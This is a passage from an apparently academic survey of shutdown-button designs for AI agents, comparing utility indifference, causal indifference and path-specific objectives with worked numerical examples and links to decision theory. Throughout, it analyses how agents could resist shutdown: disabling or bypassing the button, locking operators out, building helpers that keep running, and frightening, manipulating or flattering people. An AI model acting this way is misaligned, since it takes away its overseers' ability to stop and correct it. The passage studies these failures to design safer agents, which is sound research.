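For a shutdown button, the more serious problem is the default itself, as with the policy counterfactual and the diverted river. Taylor pointed out that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that was doing nothing. Even if impatient operators sometimes would, the AI would really be trying to find out whether its own operators were impatient. If it does something that alarms patient and impatient people alike, a press is no evidence of whether they are impatient, so the AI ignores the button. Armstrong agreed with this description.

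In the paper example, the AI therefore goes by the new text if people would have rewritten the paper anyway, but still goes by the old text if they rewrite it because they have seen the AI behave badly.

*Simplified explanation of stratification* treats distinguishing learning from manipulation as possibly a fundamental difficulty. An AI's actions may change people's minds by teaching them something or by manipulating them, and a causal graph has the same arrow from the AI's action to their decision in both cases. A commenter proposed a test in which the AI counts as helping people learn if it speeds up their progress towards the conclusion they would have reached without it. After talking with Armstrong, the commenter reported that Armstrong had instead meant that people's final conclusion might itself change for the better, which the test would count as interference.

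### Setting the wish to stop

*Stop button* needs no default policy, because it supposes the human wish directly. Its utility function is

U = B_s + V_f

V is the original, unsafe utility function, here U_N. B is 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, for example within a minute, and 0 otherwise. The subscript s means "if a human tried to press the button", and f means "if no human tried". The expected value is therefore the objective from the start of this section, with X set to the human's wish, B used as the shutdown utility function, and the weights set equal.

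Besides asking that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press, Arbital asks that it want to preserve the button and the switching mechanism. The author of the post argues along the same lines:

- **Preventing a press.** V counts only where nobody wants to press. A person who was about to press is supposed to have changed their mind, so blocking them gains the AI nothing.
- **Causing a press.** If the AI presses the button itself, it loses V. It also gains no B as long as people who want to press the button can do so.
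- **Manipulating people.** Neither term depends on how the AI's behaviour affects their wishes.
- **Preserving the button.** B requires a working button, so the AI wants people to be able to press it without having to.

The post scores several imagined scenarios that illustrate the pattern. In one, people like the AI so much that they decide nobody should ever stop it, and they destroy the button. B is then low, so the AI has reason to talk them out of it. In another, hostile aliens alter people's brains to make them want to press the button, and the AI presses it for them. Both terms are high because the AI has conveyed their wish faithfully, and it had no reason to protect their minds from the aliens.

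The author admits several other problems. Because B improves when a real wish is conveyed more reliably, the AI would build an elaborate system to monitor people and press the button as soon as it was sure they wanted it pressed. It would try to keep people alive so they could express the wish, possibly in conditions worse than death. B also covers only the AI's own shutdown. In one scenario, the AI stops on request while its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms are still high. This last problem comes from the definition of B, not the choice of variable, since a shutdown utility function that also covered helpers would give the AI a reason to make them stop.

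A commenter raised a problem that does come from setting the wish. The AI now treats the button as evidence of what people want, and that evidence can mislead. In the earlier example, the button goes down by accident in 2 per cent of runs where nobody wants a shutdown. If the AI sees a press and cannot check what people want, continuing to work is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × U_N, and shutting down is worth 0.5 × 3. It therefore shuts down if U_N is 10 but keeps working if U_N is more than 150. The commenter expected such an AI to disable any mechanism that might stop it before it was certain. An agent whose designers set the button doesn't have this uncertainty, because only the button's position matters to it.

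### Soares's objection

Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, put a dilemma to the post's author in the comments. On Monday, the AI expects less from V than the 1 unit it could get from B. It could frighten people into wanting to shut it down, but it refrains because a wish it caused itself would not put it in the s branch. On Tuesday, it starts building something lethal, and people want to stop it. By Monday's reasoning, their wish comes from ordinary causes and not from an intervention, so the AI can lock the doors and carry on. Soares asked how the AI could treat their wish as a reason to stop on Tuesday without having had a reason to produce that wish on Monday.

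The author replied that the AI would learn its policy in simulations where people's wish is set from outside. On Monday, frightening people has no effect on their wish in any simulation, so the AI never learns to do it. On Tuesday, the simulated history includes the lethal machine and everything else people might object to. The simulation then sets their wish to "stop", and locked doors lower B. If people already want to stop the AI, setting their wish to "stop" changes nothing, so the AI cannot tell that its case is different.

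This answers the dilemma for an AI that is certain one of the two interventions has occurred. Taylor's agent obeys the button for a similar reason, since a lowered button rules out the branch where U_N counts. Soares doubted that a capable AI would stay certain that an intervention had occurred. Outside training, it would notice that people's wishes respond to its behaviour, as it would have predicted from its general knowledge of the world. It might conclude that neither intervention had happened and that its utility function did not yet apply. It could then defend itself while it waited for an intervention to begin.

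He also argued that the training would reward frightening people after all, because the AI could use a scare as an experiment. If an intervention has already set people's wishes, the AI can find out which branch it is in by alarming them and seeing whether they go for the button. In the production site example, an AI that doesn't know its branch does best by waiting, which scores 6 at equal weights. An AI that spent 0.1 units on a scare to learn its branch could then choose correctly and score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 6.4.

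The author accepted that the AI would have a strong incentive to find out which branch it was in, and proposed that the simulation change people's wishes partway through, at a time the AI cannot predict. Soares replied that the AI would then ignore early requests. Suppose the time of the change has a half-life of one year. After one day, the chance that it has happened is about 0.2 per cent, so a wish to stop the AI almost certainly predates the change and is no evidence of which function counts. After twenty years, the chance is above 99.9999 per cent, and the AI takes the same wish seriously.

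The author next proposed that the s branch should include every history in which somebody wants to press the button, even once, and the f branch only those in which nobody ever does. Soares thought the AI would still want to scare people to reveal their hidden wishes. The author answered that people who want to press a button and can reach it will press it, whereas frightened people may hide their intentions until they feel safe, so the AI would do better to make the button easy to reach.

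Soares restated the idea as an AI that believes a random variable outside its control determines how strongly people want to shut it down at each moment. Its utility is B if that desire ever passes a threshold, and V otherwise. He could not quickly find a flaw in this version and counted that as progress, since such an AI has no reason to hide from people that its aims conflict with theirs. The author was less satisfied, because over a long enough period a randomly varying desire would almost certainly pass the threshold, so the AI would conclude that B applied and press the button at once.

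Soares was still uneasy about relying on a false belief, and said that it exposes the AI to bets like the ticket on alarming behaviour. The author agreed, but said in reply that the designers choose the false belief deliberately, so that people determine whether the AI stops. The author added that the designers can judge the belief's effects by comparing the utility function with the real world.

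He also compared the post's design with a simpler one that he and his colleagues already knew. In the simpler design, a hidden variable determines whether the AI should shut down. Once the button goes down, the AI acts as if the variable were true, but it doesn't treat the press as evidence. The AI in *Stop button* does treat the press as evidence, so it has a reason to keep the button working, but it has to falsely believe that nothing it does can affect whether people press it.

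### Finding the decision in a learned model

To intervene on a variable, designers have to find it in the agent's model of the world. A switch is easy to find because it has two positions that a sensor can read, and engineers can say exactly which mechanism normally moves it. A decision is harder to find because it forms over time, perhaps among several people who disagree, and an AI that has learned its model from data may not represent it as a single variable.

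*Stop button* assumes a model modular enough to contain a variable for "human wants to press the button", which the simulation holds at a chosen value from moment to moment. It suggests building two models, one for physics and one for people's actions, that exchange information only through people's bodies. Designers could then replace the model of the person without changing the physics. In a simple grid world where a simulated human maximises a reward, they would do this by adding a reward or a penalty for pressing the button.

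Human decisions are harder to alter in the AI's model, because the altered model has to produce the things people ordinarily do when they want to stop a machine. If it produces only a few stylised gestures, the AI may learn to obey only people who make those gestures. Supposing that people don't want to stop the AI is stranger still, because it requires people who watch the AI do something terrible and have no wish to intervene. The AI's data will contain few such people, if any, so its predictions about them will be guesses.

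Designers also have to say whose wish counts. Taken literally, "no human tries" means that the AI may operate only if nobody on Earth objects. The author considers counting one particular person, or only people nearby, though the latter leaves open what happens when nobody is near. A commenter observed that the approach makes progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than human wants in general, which the commenter found plausible but not certain.

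Even the post is inconsistent about which link it means. Its definition refers to a human who *tries* to press the button, while its account of the model refers to one who *wants* to. If the designers set whether the human wants to press the button, a locked door between the human and the button is downstream, and the AI will open it. If they set whether the human tries, and trying means putting a hand on the button, the door is upstream, and the AI will leave it shut.

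A spoken request is an attractive proxy for the human's decision because a microphone can record it. Carey and Everitt define their human variable as the request, which suits a chatbot that receives its instructions as messages. But a request comes after the decision, so the agent has no reason to protect the step from decision to request. Operators may be too intimidated to speak, or may not know that they have anything to object to. Removing the agent's incentive to influence a request does not ensure that the agent keeps people properly informed, as the next section shows formally. If the variable in the model is an entry in the system's log rather than the spoken words, the microphone is also upstream of the variable, and the agent will not repair it when it breaks.

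Intervening on the log entry also brings back the backup problem. Suppose the designers set the entry to "no request". In the runs where the operators want a shutdown, they ask for one, get no response, and go to cut the power. The agent then gains from disarming the backup, just as it did when the button failed to go down. In the other branch, the log shows a request that nobody made, and the operators try to restart the agent. Even a proxy that matched the decision in every real case would have these faults, because the intervention changes the proxy without changing the decision.

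## Both versions compared in one causal model

Carey and Everitt compare conditioning and intervention in one causal model and work out what designers must assume for each method to keep people safe. Both methods apply the supposition to the human's request, so the comparison doesn't vary which link in the causal chain is supposed.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The model has five variables:

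D1 → H → D2 → S → W

D1 and D2 are the agent's first and second decisions. H is the human's request, which is 0 if they ask the agent to shut down and 1 if they do not. S is 0 if the agent and every helper it has built have stopped. W is the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. The 2015 model did not include this utility, only the designers' imperfect attempt to write it down. Particular cases can have more arrows. For example, D1 affects S directly if the agent builds a helper that will not stop, and H affects S directly if the human pulls the plug.

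Carey and Everitt define three properties in this model. Write o for whatever the human has observed before deciding whether to make a request.

- An agent is obedient if it always shuts down when the request is set to "stop": P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever their observations make it the better option. If E[W | o] < E[W | o, do(S = 0)], then H = 0. An agent ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability 1 under its policy.
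- An agent is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average: E[W | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

An agent that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that its average W is at least 0. The vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better, and the obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The average W is therefore at least as high as it would be under immediate shutdown, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

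Suppose that letting the agent continue is worth 4 to the human in half of all runs and −6 in the other half, and that shutdown is worth 0. The human can tell which half they are in. If all three conditions hold, W averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If the human fails to ask for shutdown, or the agent fails to comply, W averages −1. The average is also −1 if the agent has made itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's power supply so that shutdown is worth −8. A vigilant human would then let it run even in the bad half, because −6 is better than −8.

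Vigilance is a narrower requirement than freedom from manipulation. A human who asks for shutdown every time is vigilant, even if they understand very little. Carey and Everitt also point out that an instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall letting it continue.

A weaker form of obedience, P(H = 0, S ≠ 0) = 0, covers only requests that people actually make. Suppose an operator watches a lamp, always asks for shutdown when it is red and never asks when it is green. The lamp is red in 20 of 100 runs. An agent that would comply on red but ignore a request on green never disobeys an actual request, so it is obedient in the weak sense. Under do(H = 0), however, requests also arrive in the 80 green runs, so the agent shuts down with probability 0.2.

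The difference matters if the operator comes to object to something that the lamp does not show and asks for shutdown while it is green. Carey and Everitt prove that full obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction, which means that people would do at least as well with the agent as with immediate shutdown, even if their values and behaviour changed, provided they remained vigilant.

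Working out what people want does not have the same effect. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, infers what they really want and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but if the user's values changed so that they simply wanted to be obeyed, the user's utility would be −1.

### The two algorithms

In this notation, the 2015 method has three steps. Let π1 be the rule for the agent's first decision and π2 the rule for its second.

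1. For each π1, find the π2 that maximises E[H · U_N + (1 − H) · U_S].
2. Using that π2, calculate f(π1) = E[U_N | H = 1] − E[U_S | H = 0].
3. Choose the π1 that maximises E[H · U_N + (1 − H) · (U_S + f(π1))].

H is a switch that equals 1 without a request and 0 with one. Carey and Everitt print U_N + f in place of U_S + f in the last step, and Carey repeats this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). Taken literally, this would give the agent no reason to shut down after a request, because f is constant by then and only U_N is left to maximise. But in Carey and Everitt's proof, the agent maximises U_S after a request, as in the 2015 formula.

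Causal indifference takes one step. The agent chooses both rules together to maximise

E[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E[U_S | do(H = 0)]

For both methods, Carey and Everitt use a shutdown utility function U_S, which is −k if the agent or any helper fails to stop, and 0 otherwise. They ask whether some value of k makes the agent instructable.

| | Utility indifference, by conditioning | Causal indifference, by intervention |
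|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first decision that maximises average U_N given no request ensures vigilance | Every optimal policy ensures vigilance, once k is large enough |
| Ability to shut down | Every such first decision leaves some way to obey the requests that people make | At least one policy is fully obedient |
| Chance of each instruction | Above zero under every policy | No assumption |
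| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious, once k is large enough |
| What follows for some k | The agent is instructable, but with only the weaker form of obedience | The agent is fully instructable |

### What each assumption does

Both methods make essentially the same assumption about vigilance, and neither algorithm makes it true. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption because it connects the agent's indifference about the request with the human's ability to make the right one.

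Only the conditioning version requires each instruction to have some chance of occurring, because otherwise one of its averages would be undefined. This is a strong assumption because it must hold under every policy. There would have to be some chance of a request even if the agent did nothing all day, and some chance of no request even if it set the building on fire.

The result for conditioning also assumes more caution, but only because of how Carey and Everitt state the two results. For utility indifference, they assume that every policy is cautious, so it follows directly that the agent is cautious. The argument would work just as well if they assumed this only of the policies the agent might choose.

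The different forms of obedience come from the choice between conditioning and intervention. In the lamp example, the 2015 agent picks its second decision based on its utility in the runs where a request arrives. None of those runs has a green lamp, so ignoring requests on green does not reduce its utility, and it may either obey or ignore them. Under do(H = 0), 80 out of 100 runs have both a green lamp and a request. Ignoring requests on green would then lower U_S by 0.8k, so the agent obeys them if k is large enough.

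The required k is larger when some policy disobeys only rarely. The proof for causal indifference sets k above twice the best attainable U_N, divided by the lowest nonzero probability that any policy fails to shut down under do(H = 0). If the best attainable U_N is 10 and that probability is 1 in 100, k must exceed 2 × 10 / 0.01 = 2,000. If the probability is 1 in a million, k must exceed 20 million.

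A large k has the same effect as a small branch weight on U_N. With equal weights and k = 2,000, the agent ranks policies exactly as it would with k = 1 and q = 1/2,001. Carey and Everitt set the branch weights equal but let k grow as large as the proof requires, so the effective weight on U_N can still be very small.

The remaining difference is the ability to shut down. Utility indifference requires that every first decision the agent might choose leaves it a way to stop, while causal indifference only requires that some policy does. Carey and Everitt treat this as a benefit of causal indifference, because the agent prepares for a shutdown request and refrains from building helpers that will not stop. But causal indifference changes two things about the 2015 method at once: it replaces conditioning with intervention, and it gives weight to both branches when the agent chooses its first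 decision.

Their diagram of the two methods includes only one of these changes. It shows both kinds of agent imagining that D1 has no influence on H, which is always 1 for utility indifference and can take either value for causal indifference. This describes the branch weights correctly, but conditioning on H = 1 differs from fixing H at 1. An agent that treated the press as beyond its influence would have had no reason to build the arm that pressed its button after tails.

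### Why an agent would build helpers that stop

A theorem in the 2015 paper lets us separate the two changes. Soares and colleagues consider two possible first actions. One is better by ε under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the other is better by δ under U_S if somebody does. They prove that their agent picks the action that is better under U_N, however small ε is and however large δ is.

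In their example, an agent starts a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10 units of U_N, and making the machines respond to a shutdown request reduces this by 0.01. U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a request and 0 if they stop safely.

| Machinery | U_N without a request | U_S after a request | Compensation | Total after a request |
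|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on request | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Keeps running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that keep running, because the compensation repays the whole 1,000-unit loss and adds the 0.01 it saved.

Now keep the conditional averages but drop the compensation, and give the branches fixed weights:

q · E[U_N | H = 1] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | H = 0]

The machines that keep running now score q · ε − (1 − q) · δ more than those that stop. If δ/ε is greater than q/(1 − q), the agent therefore builds machines that stop. Here δ/ε is 100,000, so the agent builds them at any q below about 0.99999. It now has a reason to care about its helpers without any use of do().

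Intervention alone does not provide that reason. An agent that maximises only E[U_N | do(H = 1)] still builds the machines that keep running. The software has no effect on whether anyone makes a request, so intervening gives the same averages as conditioning, 10 and 9.99. The condition for building machines that stop is also still δ/ε > q/(1 − q), so the δ required grows without limit as q approaches 1.

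Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to act exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody pressed the button, and also to preserve its ability to shut down. They recognised that these aims conflict, because a U_N maximiser would take the extra 0.01 units. They say that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this particular failure, but they do not show how.

Designers therefore have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to remain stoppable. Soares and colleagues warn against answering "any amount", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. A very large k creates the same risk. At k = 20 million and equal weights, the agent would give up up to 20 units of U_N to reduce the chance of a failed shutdown by one in a million.

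### The four combinations

The two choices give four designs, and three plans show how they differ.

- A device provokes the operators into making a request whenever a coin lands tails. The payoffs under U_N are those of the earlier mechanical arm, and U_S does not depend on the coin.
- The stoppable helper from the earlier example is worth 1 unit less under U_N than one that keeps running, but 3 units more under U_S.
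- The earlier bet against a press gains 0.01 units if nobody makes a request and loses 1,000 if somebody does.

The number after each plan is how much the agent expects to gain by choosing it. Where both branches count, q is 0.5.

| | All weight on the branch without a request | Weight on both branches |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning** | Builds the device (+5), rejects the stoppable helper (−1), takes the bet (+0.01) | Builds the device (+2.5), chooses the stoppable helper (+1), refuses the bet (−499.995) |
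| **Intervention** | Gains nothing from the device (0), rejects the stoppable helper (−1), takes the bet (+0.01) | Gains nothing from the device (0), chooses the stoppable helper (+1), refuses the bet (−499.995) |

The 2015 formula is in the top left and Arbital's fixed mixture is in the top right. Taylor's objective and causal indifference are both in the bottom right, but Taylor's objective moves towards the bottom left as q approaches 1.

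Intervention removes the agent's motive to manage the news, whatever the branch weights. Putting weight on both branches gives the agent a motive to build a helper that stops, with or without intervention. A design needs both changes to get both benefits.

Bad bets remain in all four cells. When both branches have weight, the agent refuses this bet because it always treats the chance of a request as 0.5. It would still refuse if the real chance were one in a million, even though the bet would then gain about 0.009 units on average. The agents in the bottom row also buy the earlier ticket on alarming behaviour.

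The same two choices arise in designs that have no request variable. Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between runs of equal length, so they neither prefer nor disprefer being shut down early. Such an agent still needs a rule for choosing when it does not know how long a run will last. One possible rule averages utility over the runs of each length and combines those averages with fixed weights. If the agent computed the averages by conditioning on length, it would belong in the top right cell.

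Suppose runs are either short or long, each length has a weight of 0.5, and a lottery ticket wins 99 units with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 1. The agent buys the ticket and arranges to be shut down if the ticket loses. All long runs then contain a win and all short runs a loss, so the plan scores 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 1 = 49, although its expected value is 0. The agent gains by choosing which runs are short, even if it has no preference between lengths. If it instead evaluated each length by intervention, the ticket would win with probability 0.01 in both and the plan would score 0.

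### Manipulation without an incentive to manipulate

Carey and Everitt also give an example in which both algorithms fail. A human is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. If the agent doesn't manipulate the human, the human asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. If the agent does, a human who wants shutdown fails to ask half the time. U_N awards 1 unit for continuing, plus any positive amount γ for manipulating. U_S subtracts 1 unit if the agent continues after a shutdown request.

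Without a request, an agent that has manipulated the human gets 1 + γ and one that has not gets 1. After a request, the agent shuts down and U_S is 0 in either case. These figures are the same under conditioning and intervention, so both agents manipulate. All four designs in the table fail, and changing q does not help as long as it stays above zero. Raising k does not help either, because the agent already obeys every request it receives.

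In a quarter of all runs, the human wants a shutdown, does not ask for one and ends up with a utility of −4. Carey and Everitt put the human's expected utility at −1/4, which is worse than immediate shutdown. The agent is obedient and shutting it down would do no harm, so only vigilance is missing, which both propositions had to assume.

The agent manipulates the human to receive γ, not to prevent a request. It would receive γ even if it could not influence the human's request at all. A real chatbot could be in the same position if users rated flattering replies more highly. It would flatter users for the ratings, and the flattery might also make them slower to end the conversation.

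Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make this distinction precise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable separately would change the utility the agent could achieve. This is possible only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's action through the variable to the agent's utility. Intervening on H removes the arrow from D1 to H, and with it the incentive. This changes only the agent's objective, so the arrow remains in the world and flattery still affects what people ask for. Carey's separate term, impact incentive, covers effects on a variable whether they help the agent or are side effects.

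### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea of ignoring some effects of an action while counting others. Their method applies to what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent evaluates an action as follows:

1. Suppose that it takes some default action, and work out what the delicate variables would be.
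2. Hold them at those values, replace the default with the action under consideration, and calculate the utility.
3. Average the result over everything the agent is uncertain about.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. By default it replies plainly, and 50 of them ask it to stop. If it flatters them, only 25 do. It earns 1 unit for each conversation that continues, so ordinary maximisation gives flattery 75 units and plain replies 50. Under the path-specific objective, the same 50 users count as having asked it to stop in either case, so both score 50 and the chatbot has no reason to flatter. But if flattery also earns 0.1 units in ratings for each conversation that continues, it scores 50 × 1.1 = 55 under this objective. The chatbot then flatters its users, and 25 people who would have asked it to stop do not.

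Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of this approach, since it blocks the path from D1 to H. In place of the real request, however, causal indifference gives H the same value in every run of a branch, while the method of Farquhar and colleagues lets H vary from run to run, as it would after the default action.

This removes one of the faults of intervention described earlier, that the agent ignored a hand reaching for the button. If the hand is already moving, a request will come even if the agent takes the default action, so the agent treats the moving hand as a reason to wind down. The agent still gains nothing by building a device that provokes a request after tails, because the default action does not include building one. The agent uses correlations that already exist but does not gain from those it creates.

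In exchange, the designers can no longer choose the branch weight. The branch with a request now counts in proportion to how often people would make a request after the default action. If they would make one in 2 runs out of 100, the agent will give up 1 unit of U_N for a stoppable helper only when this raises U_S by more than 49 units.

The method also requires more knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot establish the quantities it uses for effects over more than one time step. Once the chatbot has flattered a user, nobody can observe whether that user would have asked it to stop after a plain reply. Designers can imitate do(H = 0) by issuing shutdown requests at random, but for the path-specific objective they need a model of how people behave.

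Since side effects remain, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition. The delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many different directions. One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results shows that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

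The assumption that indifference ensures vigilance is a stability assumption about the human's request. It is more plausible for a trained operator following a written checklist than for a lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night. The choice between conditioning and intervention does not affect this assumption, because it concerns how people respond to behaviour that the agent has other reasons for.

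Carey and Everitt's own algorithm has the agent maximise its ordinary utility function, but only over policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to ensure vigilance. In their example, this restriction rules out manipulation however large γ is. But the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to W. Designers who could write W down could have the agent maximise it instead, and would have much less need for a shutdown request.

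Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that do not require W. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, designers could train the agent to spell out the plan's consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. Indifference methods could reduce the agent's incentive to lie. To support caution, designers could favour actions whose effects are small or reversible. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1. An adviser that failed to alert the human in one dangerous run out of a thousand would break it.

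## What the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory contributes

Evidential and causal decision theory, from which the two kinds of indifference take their names, both rank actions by expected utility. They disagree about how an agent should suppose that it performs an action. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023), sets the two formulas side by side. With A for an action, S for a state of the world and V for value, they are:

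- evidential: Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)
- causal: Σ P_A(S) · V(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S after conditioning on A, as if the agent had just learned that it performs A. P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent brings A about, which changes the probabilities only of things A influences. In Fusco's example, learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, writes the causal probability as P(S | do(A)), using the operation that Taylor applied to the button.

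Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box or both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An evidential decision theorist values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist points out that the $1,000,000 is already either in the closed box or not. If p is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

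Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, express the causal theory in terms of counterfactuals. They weight the value of each outcome by the probability that it would happen if the agent performed the action. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, instead sorts possibilities into hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. The agent evaluates an action under each hypothesis and averages the results, without treating the action as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

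Lewis complained that the evidential theory recommends "managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be a good sign about something the agent cannot influence. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives an example in which the good news is an option's only advantage. Two boxes each contain $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right one. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left box, but a friend who could see into both boxes would know that the payment is wasted, because their contents are the same.

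### A causal decision theorist builds the arm

Soares and colleagues borrowed Lewis's phrase to describe an agent that builds an arm to press its button when a coin lands tails. A causal decision theorist would build the arm too, although the use of Lewis's phrase suggests otherwise.

Lewis's complaint is about how an agent supposes its own action, whereas the compensation term involves supposing a later event, the press. The 2015 paper's notation distinguishes the two. In E[U_N | not-Press; a1], the bar means conditioning on not-Press, and the semicolon means only that the probabilities are those for an agent that has taken a1. In the coin example, conditioning on building the arm and intervening to build it give the same result, because building it is evidence only about its effects.

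To apply the causal theory, we sort the runs by what the agent cannot influence, namely the coin and whether the operators would press the button on their own. The table gives the agent's total utility, including compensation, assuming U_S is the same after every press.

| Coin and operators | Runs out of 100 | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, operators leave the button | 40 | 10 | 10 |
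| Tails, operators leave the button | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Heads, operators press | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Tails, operators press | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | **10** |

Building the arm is at least as good in every row and better in three. This is the same form of argument that leads causal decision theorists to take both boxes.

Building the arm causes the agent to receive more, because the compensation is part of its utility function, whereas taking one box in Newcomb's problem does not cause the box to be filled. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay, for each car an owner wrecks, the average value of the owner's remaining cars. An owner with five cars worth $10,000 each and five worth nothing can wreck the worthless ones and collect $50,000. The owner doesn't need a mistaken theory of choice to see this, and the insurer can only stop it by rewriting the policy.

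Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the charge that evidential decision theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. The arm fits this description if U_N measures how good the world is. But the agent maximises U, and the arm is an improvement as measured by U.

Changing the utility function works under either theory. An evidential decision theorist with the utility function based on Taylor's hidden die will not build the arm. When the die shows block, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent has built the arm, so having built it is no evidence of a better outcome.

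Designers could even get the causal answer from conditional probabilities. Vassend describes how evidential decision theorists handle a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of the theory advises against smoking because smokers get cancer more often. More sophisticated versions hold the gene fixed, or hold fixed an urge to smoke that reveals it, and the correlation disappears. The same method can be applied to the press by holding the coin fixed:

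0.5 · E[U_N | not-Press, heads; a1] + 0.5 · E[U_N | not-Press, tails; a1]

This comes to 5 for watching. For building, the second average is undefined if the arm never fails, because no run then combines tails with an unpressed button. If the arm jams once in a hundred times, such runs exist, and building also comes to 5. The method therefore depends on knowing which causes to hold fixed and on every combination having some chance of occurring.

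### An agent that believes nobody will press

Until somebody presses the button, the 2015 agent acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. Under this description, the choice of decision theory matters because an agent can apply a belief about the future before or after it supposes an action.

Philosophers have studied the issue as a problem about foreknowledge, which Gallow defines as knowledge of a future event, caused by that event. Suppose Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle who can see the future tells you that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy.

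In orthodox causal decision theory, you first update on what the oracle said and then ask what each action would change. The sticker doesn't change what is in the gifts, so you have no reason to prefer putting it on either one. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed supposing the action first and then updating on what the oracle said. On his proposal, if having the toy is worth 1, putting the sticker on your own gift is worth 1 and putting it on your sister's is worth 0. Gallow sides with the orthodox theory, because paying for the right to place the sticker would achieve nothing.

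The 2015 objective has the same form as Hitchcock's rule. To evaluate building the arm, the agent first supposes that it builds the arm and only then updates on the button staying up, which makes heads certain. The arm corresponds to the sticker. If an orthodox causal decision theorist maximised U_N and was told that nobody would press the button, it would see no reason to build the arm, because building it could not change how the coin lands.

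This apparent repair can bring back the original incentive to resist shutdown. Another of Gallow's cases shows why. A pauper faces a battle that he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it. Buying the armour would use up his savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow assigns the pauper's life a value of 10 and his savings a value of 1. If the pauper expects to buy the armour, he should think that he will probably survive because of it, so buying is worth 10 and going without is worth 2. If he expects not to buy it, going without is worth 11 and buying is worth 9. Under orthodox causal decision theory, he should do whatever he already expects to do.

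An agent that is certain its button will stay unpressed is in the pauper's position. In the first section's example, interfering with the button lowers the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1 and reduces U_N from 10 to 9. Suppose a press would leave U_N at 0. If the agent expects to interfere, it values interfering at 9 and leaving the button alone at 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it expects to leave the button alone, it values leaving it alone at 10 and interfering at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It will interfere whenever it is more than about 39 per cent confident that it will.

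| How the agent evaluates U_N | Gain from building the arm | Gain from preventing a press |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose the action, then condition on no press | +5 | −1 |
| Condition on no press, then suppose the action | 0 | +3 if it expects to interfere, −1.9 if it does not |
| Suppose the action and intervene on the button | 0 | −1 |

Only the intervention on the button removes both incentives. To get the same effect by giving an agent a false belief that nobody will press the button, designers would need to know the order in which the agent reasons.

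Gallow regards this sensitivity to the agent's own predictions as a fault in causal decision theory, but an old one that also arises without oracles. He adds that the theory is right about what the armour achieves in each case. That defence does not help with shutdown, because the designers wanted to avoid an agent that correctly believes its interference is keeping it running.

### What else would have been different

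Replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, as Soares and colleagues suggested, is not enough to rule out backtracking. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who has taken both of Newcomb's boxes in front of a perfect predictor and walked away with $1,000. Two remarks about this person can each sound true:

- Had you taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have a million.
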